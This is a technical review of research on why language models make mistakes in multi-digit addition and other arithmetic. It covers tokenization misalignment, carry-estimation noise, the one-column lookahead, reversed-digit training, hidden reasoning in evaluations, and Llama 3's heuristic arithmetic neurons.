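
| Model | Misalignments and close carries, share of mistakes | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
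| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Every model except GPT-5 nearly always shifts the second number to the right, as if the first number were longer. The researchers suggest that this comes from the habit of writing the longer number first.

These patterns are correlations, but some experimental evidence supports them. In a 2024 study that Bie and colleagues cite, Singh and Strouse used separators to group digits in threes from the right, and GPT-4's accuracy improved. However, the models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall, so the errors may come from mixing tokens of different lengths rather than from long tokens alone.

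### Independent errors or exhausted depth?

Bie and colleagues describe close carry errors with a one-parameter model. It assumes that the language model gets every ordinary digit right and makes a mistake at each close carry independently, with the same probability p. The probability that the language model gets a sum with n close carries right is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ.

In a random sum, about one column in five is a close carry. The table shows this model's predictions for p = 2%. For comparison, the table's last column describes a hypothetical model that carries digit by digit from the units for up to 40 steps and guesses any carry it can't reach.

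| Digits | Close carries | Independent errors, p = 2% | Room for 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| 40 | 8 | 85% | 100% |
| 45 | 9 | 83% | 3% |
| 60 | 12 | 78% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 20 | 67% | almost 0% |

The values in the last column drop steeply because the model has to guess every missing carry. At 45 digits, it has to guess five carries, and it gets all five right about one time in 32.

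The two explanations also predict errors in different places. If the model has run out of depth, errors should be concentrated at the left end of the answer, where the carries depend on the most columns, but if errors are independent, they should be spread almost evenly. To test independence, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They set p, the probability of getting a close carry wrong, to match each model's error rate, and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent, the probability of getting exactly i right first is p(1 − p)ⁱ, which for p = 2% falls only from 2% at i = 0 to 1.5% at i = 14.

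Gemma 3 27B's results matched this prediction closely, and the other models' results were often close to it. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits. Overall, the results are evidence against the explanation that the models carry column by column and run out of layers.

But they do not rule out a different fixed limit. Suppose a model works out each carry from only the two nearest columns to the right. Those columns determine the carry unless the digits in each add up to 9, which happens about once in a hundred times. If the model guesses in those cases, it will get roughly 60% of random hundred-digit sums right. Its accuracy will decline smoothly as the numbers get longer, and its errors will be scattered across the answer and will all count as close carry errors. The results would look much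 like independent errors with a p of 2% or 3%, even though the errors all come from the same kind of sum.

Random sums do little to distinguish these two possibilities, because they rarely contain long runs of columns that each add up to 9. Fewer than one random hundred-digit sum in a thousand has a run of five or more. A better test would use sums built to contain such runs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes sums of this kind, with up to six digits. The three versions of the model in that study got 96.8% to 100% right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the sum only appeared to have a long chain of carries. This is the opposite of what a short reach would produce, but the study tests computation that models write out, so it is weak evidence about direct answers.

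### Did the models reason before answering?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which can generate hidden tokens before the visible reply even when told to write just the answer. Bie and colleagues call the models they tested frontier reasoning models, but they do not state the reasoning effort, token budget or other interface settings for any of them.

No setting could have guaranteed direct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese version of its guide to reasoning in Gemini, users can give this model a reasoning budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens but cannot turn reasoning off. If they set no budget, the model controls when and how long it reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same default, but a budget of 0 turns its reasoning off. Both models' scores may therefore reflect a good deal of hidden reasoning. GPT-5's scores depend on an effort setting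 that the study does not report.

The results for the other three models come closer to testing direct answers. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B have no hidden reasoning mode, and Claude Opus 4.1 uses its own only if the request enables it. Even these models used many forward passes, because each token takes one, and a 101-digit answer takes 34 tokens for GPT-4o and 101 for Gemma.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, it had many more passes available, so its mistakes are weak evidence about the depth of a single pass. This problem affects the evidence for independent errors less, because the model that best fits that pattern is Gemma 3 27B. However, misalignments and close carries together account for only 55.6% of Gemma's mistakes.

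Hidden reasoning can raise scores substantially. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's output or its state at a given point. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning effort and 25.2% with reasoning off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 63.8% and 8.6%.

A token limit can distort the shape of an accuracy curve. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave GPT-5 binary sums at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 reached its token limit before answering in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on how they wrote the numbers. This happened most often at intermediate lengths, so GPT-5 sometimes scored better on longer sums. Excluding the unfinished replies would have raised its accuracy at some of these lengths by as much as 58 percentage points.

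### How to check that an answer is direct

A model's visible reply doesn't show whether it reasoned first. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for replies as short as a single digit in its counting tests, but the model typically used about 1,800 reasoning tokens per question. A tester should choose a model whose reasoning can be switched off, switch it off explicitly, and give the model no tools.

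The next step is to check the usage record returned with each reply, because setting the reasoning budget to 0 may not turn reasoning off. In *Gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025 breaks the thinking_budget parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Joe1 reports setting the budget to 0 and getting a reply that had used 15,226 reasoning tokens. Google's interface lists the number of reasoning tokens as thoughts_token_count. If this entry is missing, the model generated no reasoning tokens, according to a reply to Belen_Cebrian in another thread on the forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash problems while trying to deactivate thinking*.

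Leaving the setting at its default is risky too, because defaults differ. *AI4Fire* (2026), a set of tests about wildfires, sent no reasoning settings. The Claude models reported no reasoning tokens, while the median across tasks ranged from 0 to 55 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and from 197 to 1,158 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also warns that a reported zero does not prove that reasoning was off, since the intermediary service that passes on the requests may drop or change settings.

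The tester can also check the response time and cost. A hundred-digit sum needs at most about a hundred tokens, so a bill for several thousand means that the model generated other text before the answer. Joe1 noticed both the delay and the charge. To find out whether the model used tools, the tester can look for tool calls in the record of the exchange. The most reliable method is to run an open model on one's own computer with no tools connected, because the tester can then see every token the model generates.

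### Later tests with reasoning switched off

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues reported testing GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on binary addition, using each provider's control to disable reasoning. They gave the models pairs of binary numbers with 8 to 128 digits, with 128 sums per length. None of the four reached 90% accuracy at 128 binary digits, or about 39 decimal digits. GPT-5 also fell short of this threshold at medium reasoning effort.

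Altabaa and colleagues also trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on binary addition. The models learned to add only short numbers, but their accuracy on longer ones improved with more training data and varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and training examples. Since every model had four layers, the researchers attribute the failures to learning rather than to what four layers can compute.

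*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's existing layers can be enough for adding long numbers. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on numbers of up to 30 digits, with almost the same prompt as *AI-rithmetic*. The model got 2% or less right at every length from 17 digits on, which looks like the collapse that having too few layers would cause. An AI agent then designed extra attention heads and neurons for addition and wrote their weights into the existing layers without training them. The altered model got every test sum right at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent could run it only on numbers of up to 12 digits while working on it.

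The agent added no layers, so the original model cannot have failed because it had too few. The agent did widen the layers, and some of the parts it added calculate with 64-bit precision. Conventional training did not produce a comparable solution. When Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits, its accuracy was 91.5% on those lengths but 13% on 13 to 20 digits and 0% on 21 to 30.

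The agent repeated the work in separate sessions and produced ten altered models, five of them based on a smaller version of Qwen. All ten have a limited reach and can fail when 5 to 8 columns in a row, depending on the model, each add up to 9. Such runs are so rare that none of the models made a mistake on its 3,000 random sums.

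## Why carries fail inside the model: adding several numbers at once

When two numbers with random digits are added, the digits in one column in ten sum to 9, so whether that column carries depends on the columns to its right. With three numbers, the carry into a column can also be 2, so the column's own carry depends on the columns to its right whenever its digit sum ends in 8 or 9, which happens in one column in five. Sums of several numbers therefore produce many more carry mistakes to study.

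Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. They started the model's reply with the problem and an equals sign, so it had to begin answering immediately. Qwen3 writes one digit per token, and they recorded its activations at each digit, stopping at the first wrong one, so every recorded pass had only correct digits before it. Most of the detailed analysis concerns the fifth digit, for which they chose equal numbers of problems with carries of 0, 1 and 2.

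Qwen3-4B got 86.26% of the digits right but only 28.1% of the whole sums. Of its 705 mistakes at the fifth digit, 657 were off by exactly one, as they would be if the carry were wrong.

### A carry as a rounded estimate

Wen and colleagues explain these mistakes with the carry potential, the total of the lower places in units of the current one. With sₖ again standing for the sum of column k, it is

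Φₖ = sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + … + s₀/10ᵏ.

In their example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Adding it to the hundreds column's sum of 5 gives 6, and the answer is 651.

Their hypothesis, the noisy quantization model, is that the network estimates the carry potential with a slight error and rounds the estimate down to get the carry. The estimate is Φ + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

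The error rate follows from this. Write Φ as n + f, where n is the true carry and f the fraction left over. The carry comes out one too low if the noise pushes the estimate below n, which means ε < −f. It comes out one too high if the noise pushes the estimate up to n + 1, which means ε ≥ 1 − f. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, then

P(too low) = Q(f/σ)

P(too high) = Q((1 − f)/σ).

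The total error rate is the sum of the two, as long as σ is small enough that the estimate is almost never off by more than one carry. The total is high when Φ is at a whole number and close to zero between whole numbers.

The measured error rates had this shape. The best fit gave σ ≈ 0.05 and accounted for 80% of the variation. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, with σ ≈ 0.05 on twelve-digit numbers, and in Gemma-3-4B, with σ ≈ 0.07. The close carry errors of larger commercial models also fall where the carry potential is near a whole number. When Qwen3-4B had to add four or five numbers, the fitted noise rose to 0.12 and 0.25. The formula then gives these error rates for a single carry:

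| Distance of Φ from the nearest whole number | Three numbers (σ = 0.05) | Four numbers (σ = 0.12) | Five numbers (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

One of the paper's transcripts includes the sum 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401. The millions column sums to 18, and the digits below it add up to 899,060, so the carry potential is about 0.9 and the digit should be 8. The model wrote 9, then 000 where 899 belonged, which kept the total close to the true one.

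The fit predicts where the mistakes fall better than it predicts their number. If the fractions f are spread evenly, noise of 0.05 makes about 4% of carries wrong. With ten such carries per sum, about 67% of the sums would be correct, far more than the 28.1% that Qwen3-4B got right. For Qwen3-8B the same calculation gives 61%, close to the actual 56.3%. So the smaller model probably makes many mistakes for other reasons, or its noise at some positions is larger than the single fitted value.

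### What the final layer contains when the digit is wrong

Linear probes on the final layer at the fifth digit were 98.81% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write, 98.60% for the last digit of the column sum, 96.84% for the carry and 94.85% for the correct digit. These averages include many cases in which the model was right, where a probe can predict the correct digit just by detecting the digit the model is about to write.

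Wen and colleagues also trained a small network as a probe to predict the correct digit from the model's final layer. Replacing the model's predictions with the probe's corrected 31.73% of the wrong digits. A probe that only copied the model's choice would have corrected none, so the final layer contains some information that the model did not use.

They then built a consistency check from two probes, one for the last digit of the column sum and one for the carry potential. Suppose the first probe gives 5 and the second gives 1.51. With a tolerance of 0.1, the potential lies between 1.41 and 1.61, so the carry must be 1 and the digit must be 6. If the model writes 7, the check changes it to 6. If the second probe gives 1.96 instead, the carry could be 1 or 2, and the check accepts either 6 or 7.

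| Qwen3-4B, three ten-digit numbers | Digits right | Whole sums right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | 28.1% |
| Check with tolerance 0 | 87.27% | 23.2% |
| Check with tolerance 0.1 | 89.56% | 32.4% |
| Check with tolerance 0.12 | 89.73% | 33.0% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the check corrected 30.46% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. With no tolerance, it corrected 44.39% of the wrong digits but made about 6% of the right ones wrong. Because right digits are much more common, fewer whole sums were correct with no tolerance.

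These corrections are evidence that the model did not run out of serial steps. If it had run out of layers before computing the carry, no probe could find the correct value in the network. When a probe does recover the correct digit from the final layer, the model had done most of the computation but converted the result into the wrong token.

The timing also suggests that the model is not short of layers. Probes found almost nothing about the current digit in the first 23 layers. At layer 24, with twelve layers left, the column sum and the correct digit both became readable, and the error in the estimated carry potential dropped. When the model's own scoring step was applied early, to the intermediate layers, it could not pick out the digit until about layer 30. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which digits become readable in the hidden layers before the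 layers near the output rank the correct token first.

However, the probes in the consistency check have two hidden layers, so they may carry out a last step that the model never did. Wen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the probes read by shifting final-layer vectors along the line from cases with a carry of 1 to cases with a carry of 2. The written digit changed from 4 to 5. Mistaken cases near the threshold changed after smaller shifts than secure ones, as the noise model predicts. But the final layer is so close to the output that a shift towards "5" would raise the score of 5 even if the shift had nothing to do with carries. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the arithmetic, and that they studied mainly addition.

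There is also some doubt about whether the carry is the main source of error. When the researchers gave the check the true carry and had it estimate the column sum, digit accuracy rose to 96.0%. With the true column sum and an estimated carry, accuracy reached only 90.5%, and they conclude that the carry estimate is the bottleneck. But most of that gap comes from correct digits that the check made wrong. Among the digits the model got wrong, the two versions corrected nearly the same share, 69.3% and 65.4%, so in those cases the column sum was almost as hard to recover as the carry.

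### Looking only one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) offer a different explanation in *The Lookahead Limitation*. In their account, a model that writes from left to right works out each carry from the next column alone. If the smallest and largest carries that could come into that column lead to the same carry out of it, the model uses that value. Otherwise, it guesses between the two possible values.

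In 147 + 293, the tens column sums to 13 and carries 1 to the hundreds whatever happens in the units. In 147 + 255, the tens column sums to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the model has to guess. When four numbers are added, a column can receive a carry of up to 3. The tens column of 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 sums to 28, so it carries either 2 or 3 to the hundreds, depending on the carry from the units.

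Baeumel and colleagues tested this on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each count. They calculated the expected accuracy by treating all possible column sums as equally likely. For two numbers, 18 of the 19 possible sums settle the carry and the other, 9, leads to a guess, which gives 97.4%. But 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the rule should give 95%. The table shows both predictions next to two models' accuracy on the hundreds digit, taken from the first version of the study. Neither model was given a solved example.

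| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction with real frequencies | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |

Accuracy declines roughly as predicted, though both models do worse than the rule when there are many numbers to add. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that such sums are rare in the training text. They describe the rule as an upper bound, but Gemma-2-9B, which they tested for the final version of the paper, got the hundreds digit of two-number sums right 98.8% of the time. If a tenth of the sums have a tens column of 9, this model must get at least 88% of those right, so it cannot be guessing on them.

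A finer test used five sets of 100 two-number sums, each with a different pattern of carries. In the three sets where the tens digits alone determine whether a carry reaches the hundreds, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens digits summed to 9 and a carry arrived from the units, as in 246 + 155, they scored 77% and 81%. When the tens digits summed to 9 and no carry arrived, as in 256 + 142, they scored 71% and 86%.

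Baeumel and colleagues also found that while Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were writing the hundreds digit, linear probes could read the tens digit of the answer from inside the models fairly well, but the units digit with less than 24% accuracy. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers then copied the activations of neurons associated with the tens digit from 347 + 482, where the tens column carries, into 347 + 231, where it does not. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by an average of 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. These neurons therefore pass on a carry from the tens column to the hundreds column. The experiment does not show whether other parts of the model pass on information from columns further to the right.

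Llama 3 writes up to three digits per token. Llama-3-8B got every sum right in the two difficult sets of three-digit sums, including those where a carry passes from the units through the tens to the hundreds, and it wrote each answer as a single token. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry passes through just as many columns, from the tens through the hundreds to the thousands, but the model has to write the thousands digit before the token that holds the lower three digits. On sums of this kind, its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. A shortage of serial steps cannot explain the difference, because the number of layers and the length of the carry chain were the same. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern, even though it has 80 layers and the 8B model has 32.

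### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict mistakes at borderline columns, so the bathtub curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. Whether a column is borderline depends on the carry potential alone under the noise model, and on the sum of the next column alone under the lookahead rule. Testing the following sums would distinguish the two. The noise column uses σ = 0.05, which comes from a different model and longer sums, so the order of its values matters more than the exact values.

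| Sum | Tens column | Carry potential into the hundreds | Error rate from noise | Error rate from one-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 + 341 | 9 | 0.92 | 5% | 50% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 251 + 351 | 10 | 1.02 | 34% | 0% |
| 149 + 249 | 8 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |

Neither group published a test built around such pairs, but Baeumel and colleagues' five sets allow a rough comparison. In the two difficult sets, guessing would give 50%. If the digits were otherwise random, noise of 0.05 would give about 69% for sums like 246 + 155 and 76% for sums like 256 + 142. The measured scores, from 71% to 86%, are closer to these figures than to 50%. In the easier sets, the same noise would cause at most two or three mistakes per hundred sums, too few to contradict the near-perfect results.

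The noise model is also consistent with the poor readability of the units digit. A carry potential into the hundreds counts the units column at only a hundredth of its value, and a noisy total can include that contribution even if the exact units digit can't be read.

The lookahead rule's one clear advantage is that it predicts the effect of adding more numbers without adjustment, because each extra number makes more column sums ambiguous. In the noise model, whole numbers stay one unit apart however many are added, so Wen and colleagues have to raise the noise from 0.05 to 0.25 as the count grows. They suggest that the noise grows because the model's attention is spread over more digits, but they have not derived the increase.

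A strict limit of one column is also hard to reconcile with *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (2025), which reports that different attention heads handle carries of different lengths. Intervening in Mistral-7B while it ran, without adding layers, raised its accuracy on twenty-digit sums from 2% to 38%.

Both explanations may also describe an incomplete stage of learning. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch to add and subtract with 99.999% accuracy. These models use circuits that follow a carry through several columns. Wen and colleagues compared partly and fully trained versions of such a model. The partly trained version still had the bathtub curve, while the fully trained one had more separate clusters of activations for different digits. The transformer architecture therefore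 does not force a model to rely on a vague estimate of the carry.

### Writing the lowest digit first

If the model writes the answer's digits in reverse order (156 instead of 651 for 123 + 392 + 136), it doesn't need to look ahead or estimate a total of all the lower places.

The best-known early test is by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They trained NanoGPT, a transformer with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, only on sums of two numbers with up to three digits each. They balanced the training set by number length and number of carries, because random sums rarely contain very short numbers and often have one or two carries.

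With answers written in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With the answer's digits reversed, accuracy jumped from near zero to near perfect at around 2,500 examples. In one comparison, the final scores were 87.18% for the usual order and 99.97% for the reversed order. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by proving that an algorithm writing the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, while one writing the lowest digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

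The usual order probably does worse because it requires a function that is harder to learn from examples. A shortage of depth could also explain why reversal helps, since reversal gives the model more passes to work out a carry as well as an easier rule. But for sums with only three columns, carry lookahead finds the carries in two rounds and the school method takes three steps, so six layers should have been enough in either order.

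The reversed models did not learn one general rule for all columns either. When Lee and colleagues left out training examples with a 5 in the units place, the reversed model correctly answered only 66% of sums with a 5 there, compared with 76.70% for the model trained in the usual order. Both kinds of model also did poorly on numbers longer than those in training.

Later studies suggest why the usual order is hard to learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the leading digits of an answer contain clues to the later ones. For example, if the sum of two single digits starts with a 1, its second digit is more likely to be small. During ordinary training the model is given the correct leading digits, so it can learn to use these clues instead of learning to add. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers trained on addition master the highest digit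 first and the units last. A model that relied on exact carries from the right would probably learn the digits in the opposite order.

Reversal is less useful for a model already trained on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning such models on reversed answers could lower their accuracy, because the reversed order conflicted with the order in their pre-training data. But Zhang-Li and colleagues (2024, cited by Baeumel and colleagues) improved a language model's arithmetic by making it work from right to left.

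## Many small rules instead of one algorithm: arithmetic neurons in Llama 3

In both noisy rounding and one-column lookahead, a model works out a carry and sometimes gets it wrong. For short numbers, a model may not need carries at all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) examined single neurons in the open model Llama 3 8B and concluded that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers.

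Every operand and answer fits in one token, so the experiments test what the model can compute in a single forward pass. For example, "226 − 68 =" is four tokens, and the next token is the complete answer, 158. The operands generally ranged from 0 to 300, the prompts contained no solved examples, and the researchers did not fine-tune the model on arithmetic. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions (rounded down to a whole number) and 84% of multiplications.

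### From 32 layers to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. They copied each part's output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, into the run on 226 − 68 and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. If r is the original answer, r′ the other problem's answer, and P and P* the probabilities before and after the patch, then

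effect = ½ · [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)].

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 60% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 5%. The first term is 4 and the second is 0.5, so the effect is 2.25. A patch that changes nothing has an effect of 0.

Most of the MLPs mattered, but very few of the attention heads (the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention) did. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. Three of the heads are used in all four operations, and each copies information from one token to the equals sign. The head in layer 2 (counting from 0) copies the operator, the one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and the one in layer 16 copies the first. The MLPs at the equals sign then combine this information.

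To check that these parts are enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other part with its average over all the arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the particular problem. They then divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any token. If NL stands for this ratio, the circuit's faithfulness is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing)),

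where "nothing" means that every part has its average output. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the answers right. If the right answer scores 19.6 and a wrong one scores 20, NL is 0.98, but the model still writes the wrong answer.

The researchers then used linear probes to find where the answer appears. For each layer and position, they trained a probe to pick the right answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 on. In a follow-up study of the same model, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), probes first got more than half of the answers right at layer 19. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *All for One* by restricting the model. They kept the early layers from computing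 anything specific to the problem, let information move between positions only in a few middle layers, and left the remaining computation to the last token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of mental arithmetic tasks.

Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in the second half of the model one at a time and found that the 200 most important in each layer, about 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness. This comes to 3,200 neurons for each operation. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, so the model can't be using a separate neuron to store the answer for each pair.

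### Following 226 − 68 through the rules

A neuron in an MLP compares the incoming vector with a pattern learned in training, and fires more strongly the better they match. When it fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers can convert this vector into token scores, the same way the model does after its last layer, to see which answers the neuron makes more likely.

Nikankin and colleagues trace three neurons that fire on 226 − 68. The first depends only on the second operand and fires when dividing it by 50 leaves a remainder between 5 and 25; for 68, the remainder is 18. This neuron doesn't raise the score of any particular answer and probably supplies information to later layers, so the researchers call its rule indirect. The other two neurons follow direct rules, meaning that they raise the scores of specific answers. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 does this for answers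 from 150 to 180 when the difference lies in that range. The third neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8.

The two direct rules leave three candidates, 158, 168 and 178, and further rules have to separate them. Suppose that another neuron favours answers with a 5 in the tens place, and that every rule adds one point:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Points |
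|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 157 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Each rule fits many wrong answers, but only 158 fits all three. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and their contributions differ in size.

On paper, this subtraction takes two borrows in a row. The units column borrows from the tens because 6 is less than 8. That leaves 1 − 6 in the tens column, which then borrows from the hundreds. Neither the rule about the range nor the rule about the last digit involves a borrow. The first needs only the rough size of the two numbers, and the second needs only the 6 and the 8.

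### Sorting the neurons into types

The researchers examined many neurons by eye, defined five types of rule, and wrote a program to match each neuron to these types. The first three types can apply to an operand or the answer.

| Type | Condition | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The number lies in an interval | Neuron 9208, layer 31: sums from 240 to 270 |
| Remainder | The number leaves a certain remainder | Neuron 1463, layer 17: operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
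| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | Neuron 747, layer 16: differences below 100 that end in 5 |
| Equal operands | Both operands are the same | Neuron 8806, layer 30: favours 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | The quotient is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | A set such as 4, 5 and 7 |

To test whether a neuron implements a rule that covers k problems, the program takes the k problems on which the neuron is most active and checks how many of them the rule covers. For direct rules, it also weights the activity by how much the neuron favours the correct answer. The neuron counts as implementing the rule if the rule covers at least 60% of those k problems. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement at least one rule, and many implement several.

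The 60% threshold is easier to reach by chance for some rules than for others. Only about 9% of the subtractions have an answer from 150 to 180, so a neuron that fired at random would overlap with a rule for that range by about 9%. Half of all numbers are even, so the same neuron would overlap with a rule about even operands by about 50%. The program also tries many rules on each neuron, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number, which makes an accidental match more likely. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches it produces.

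The follow-up study suggests that the labels are useful but rough, because they partly depend on how the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues used the same types and threshold on three Llama 3 models, and wrote each problem in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. They found a core of neurons that matter in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, nearly all of these shared neurons received a label in every format for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the labels overlapped far more than expected by chance. But averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% kept exactly the same types in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication.

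### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing a rule should mainly hurt the problems it covers. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set all of its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. The model had solved all of these problems before the removal. Its average accuracy afterwards was:

| Operation | Problems the rule covers | Other problems |
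|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The gap is 30 percentage points for addition but only 9 for multiplication, so the evidence for separate rules is much weaker for multiplication. Even for addition, the model solved more than half of the problems that should have depended on the missing rule. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on every problem their rule covers, and each problem draws on several rules, so the others can make up for a missing one.

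In a second test, the researchers removed neurons for several rules at once. For each problem, they used the operands and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best fit those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that didn't apply. The result was the same in Llama 3 70B. These results partly address the worry about the threshold, because if the labels were meaningless, the researchers couldn't have used them to predict which neurons a given problem needs.

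However, neither test shows that the model adds by using separate rules of thumb. A neuron that handles sums ending in 8 would matter most for those sums even if it were one part of a well-organised method for adding.

### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristic neurons give the correct answer too little support. Together, these neurons added slightly more to the correct answer's score on the solved problems than on the failed ones. A shortage of applicable rules doesn't explain the failures, since the failed problems had more neurons whose rules applied, on average.

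That is a strong conclusion to draw from a slight difference between two groups of 50. The sum also covers only the correct answer's score, but the model's choice depends on whether any wrong answer scores higher. In the example above, if a badly tuned neuron gave 168 two extra points, the model would choose it over 158 even if 158 had all three of its points.

The researchers found the circuit using only problems the model solved correctly. This keeps irrelevant parts out, but the circuit then describes only how the model succeeds. When the model fails, it could be using the same neurons badly or using other parts altogether.

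Naganna and colleagues tested this with problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from a switch to a different one. But some of the copied neurons write the answer, so the copy may carry over the finished answer. The experiment shows that the later parts of the model can use the right activations when they receive them, but not which rule went wrong in the failed run.

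Their accuracy figures are more telling about depth. They tested every one of the 2,520 multiplications that they could use with answers below 1,000, again with the whole answer in one token:

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Llama 3 8B solved 2,442 of the products in code and 1,899 in symbols, so it got at least 543 products right in code but wrong in symbols. Those mistakes cannot be explained by the model having too few layers to multiply, because it had the same layers and the same multiplications to do both times.

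### How the rules form during training

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model first learns one method of arithmetic and later replaces it with another. They studied Pythia-6.9B, an older open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They compared the final copy, from step 143,000, with earlier ones going back to step 23,000, the first that could do arithmetic reasonably well.

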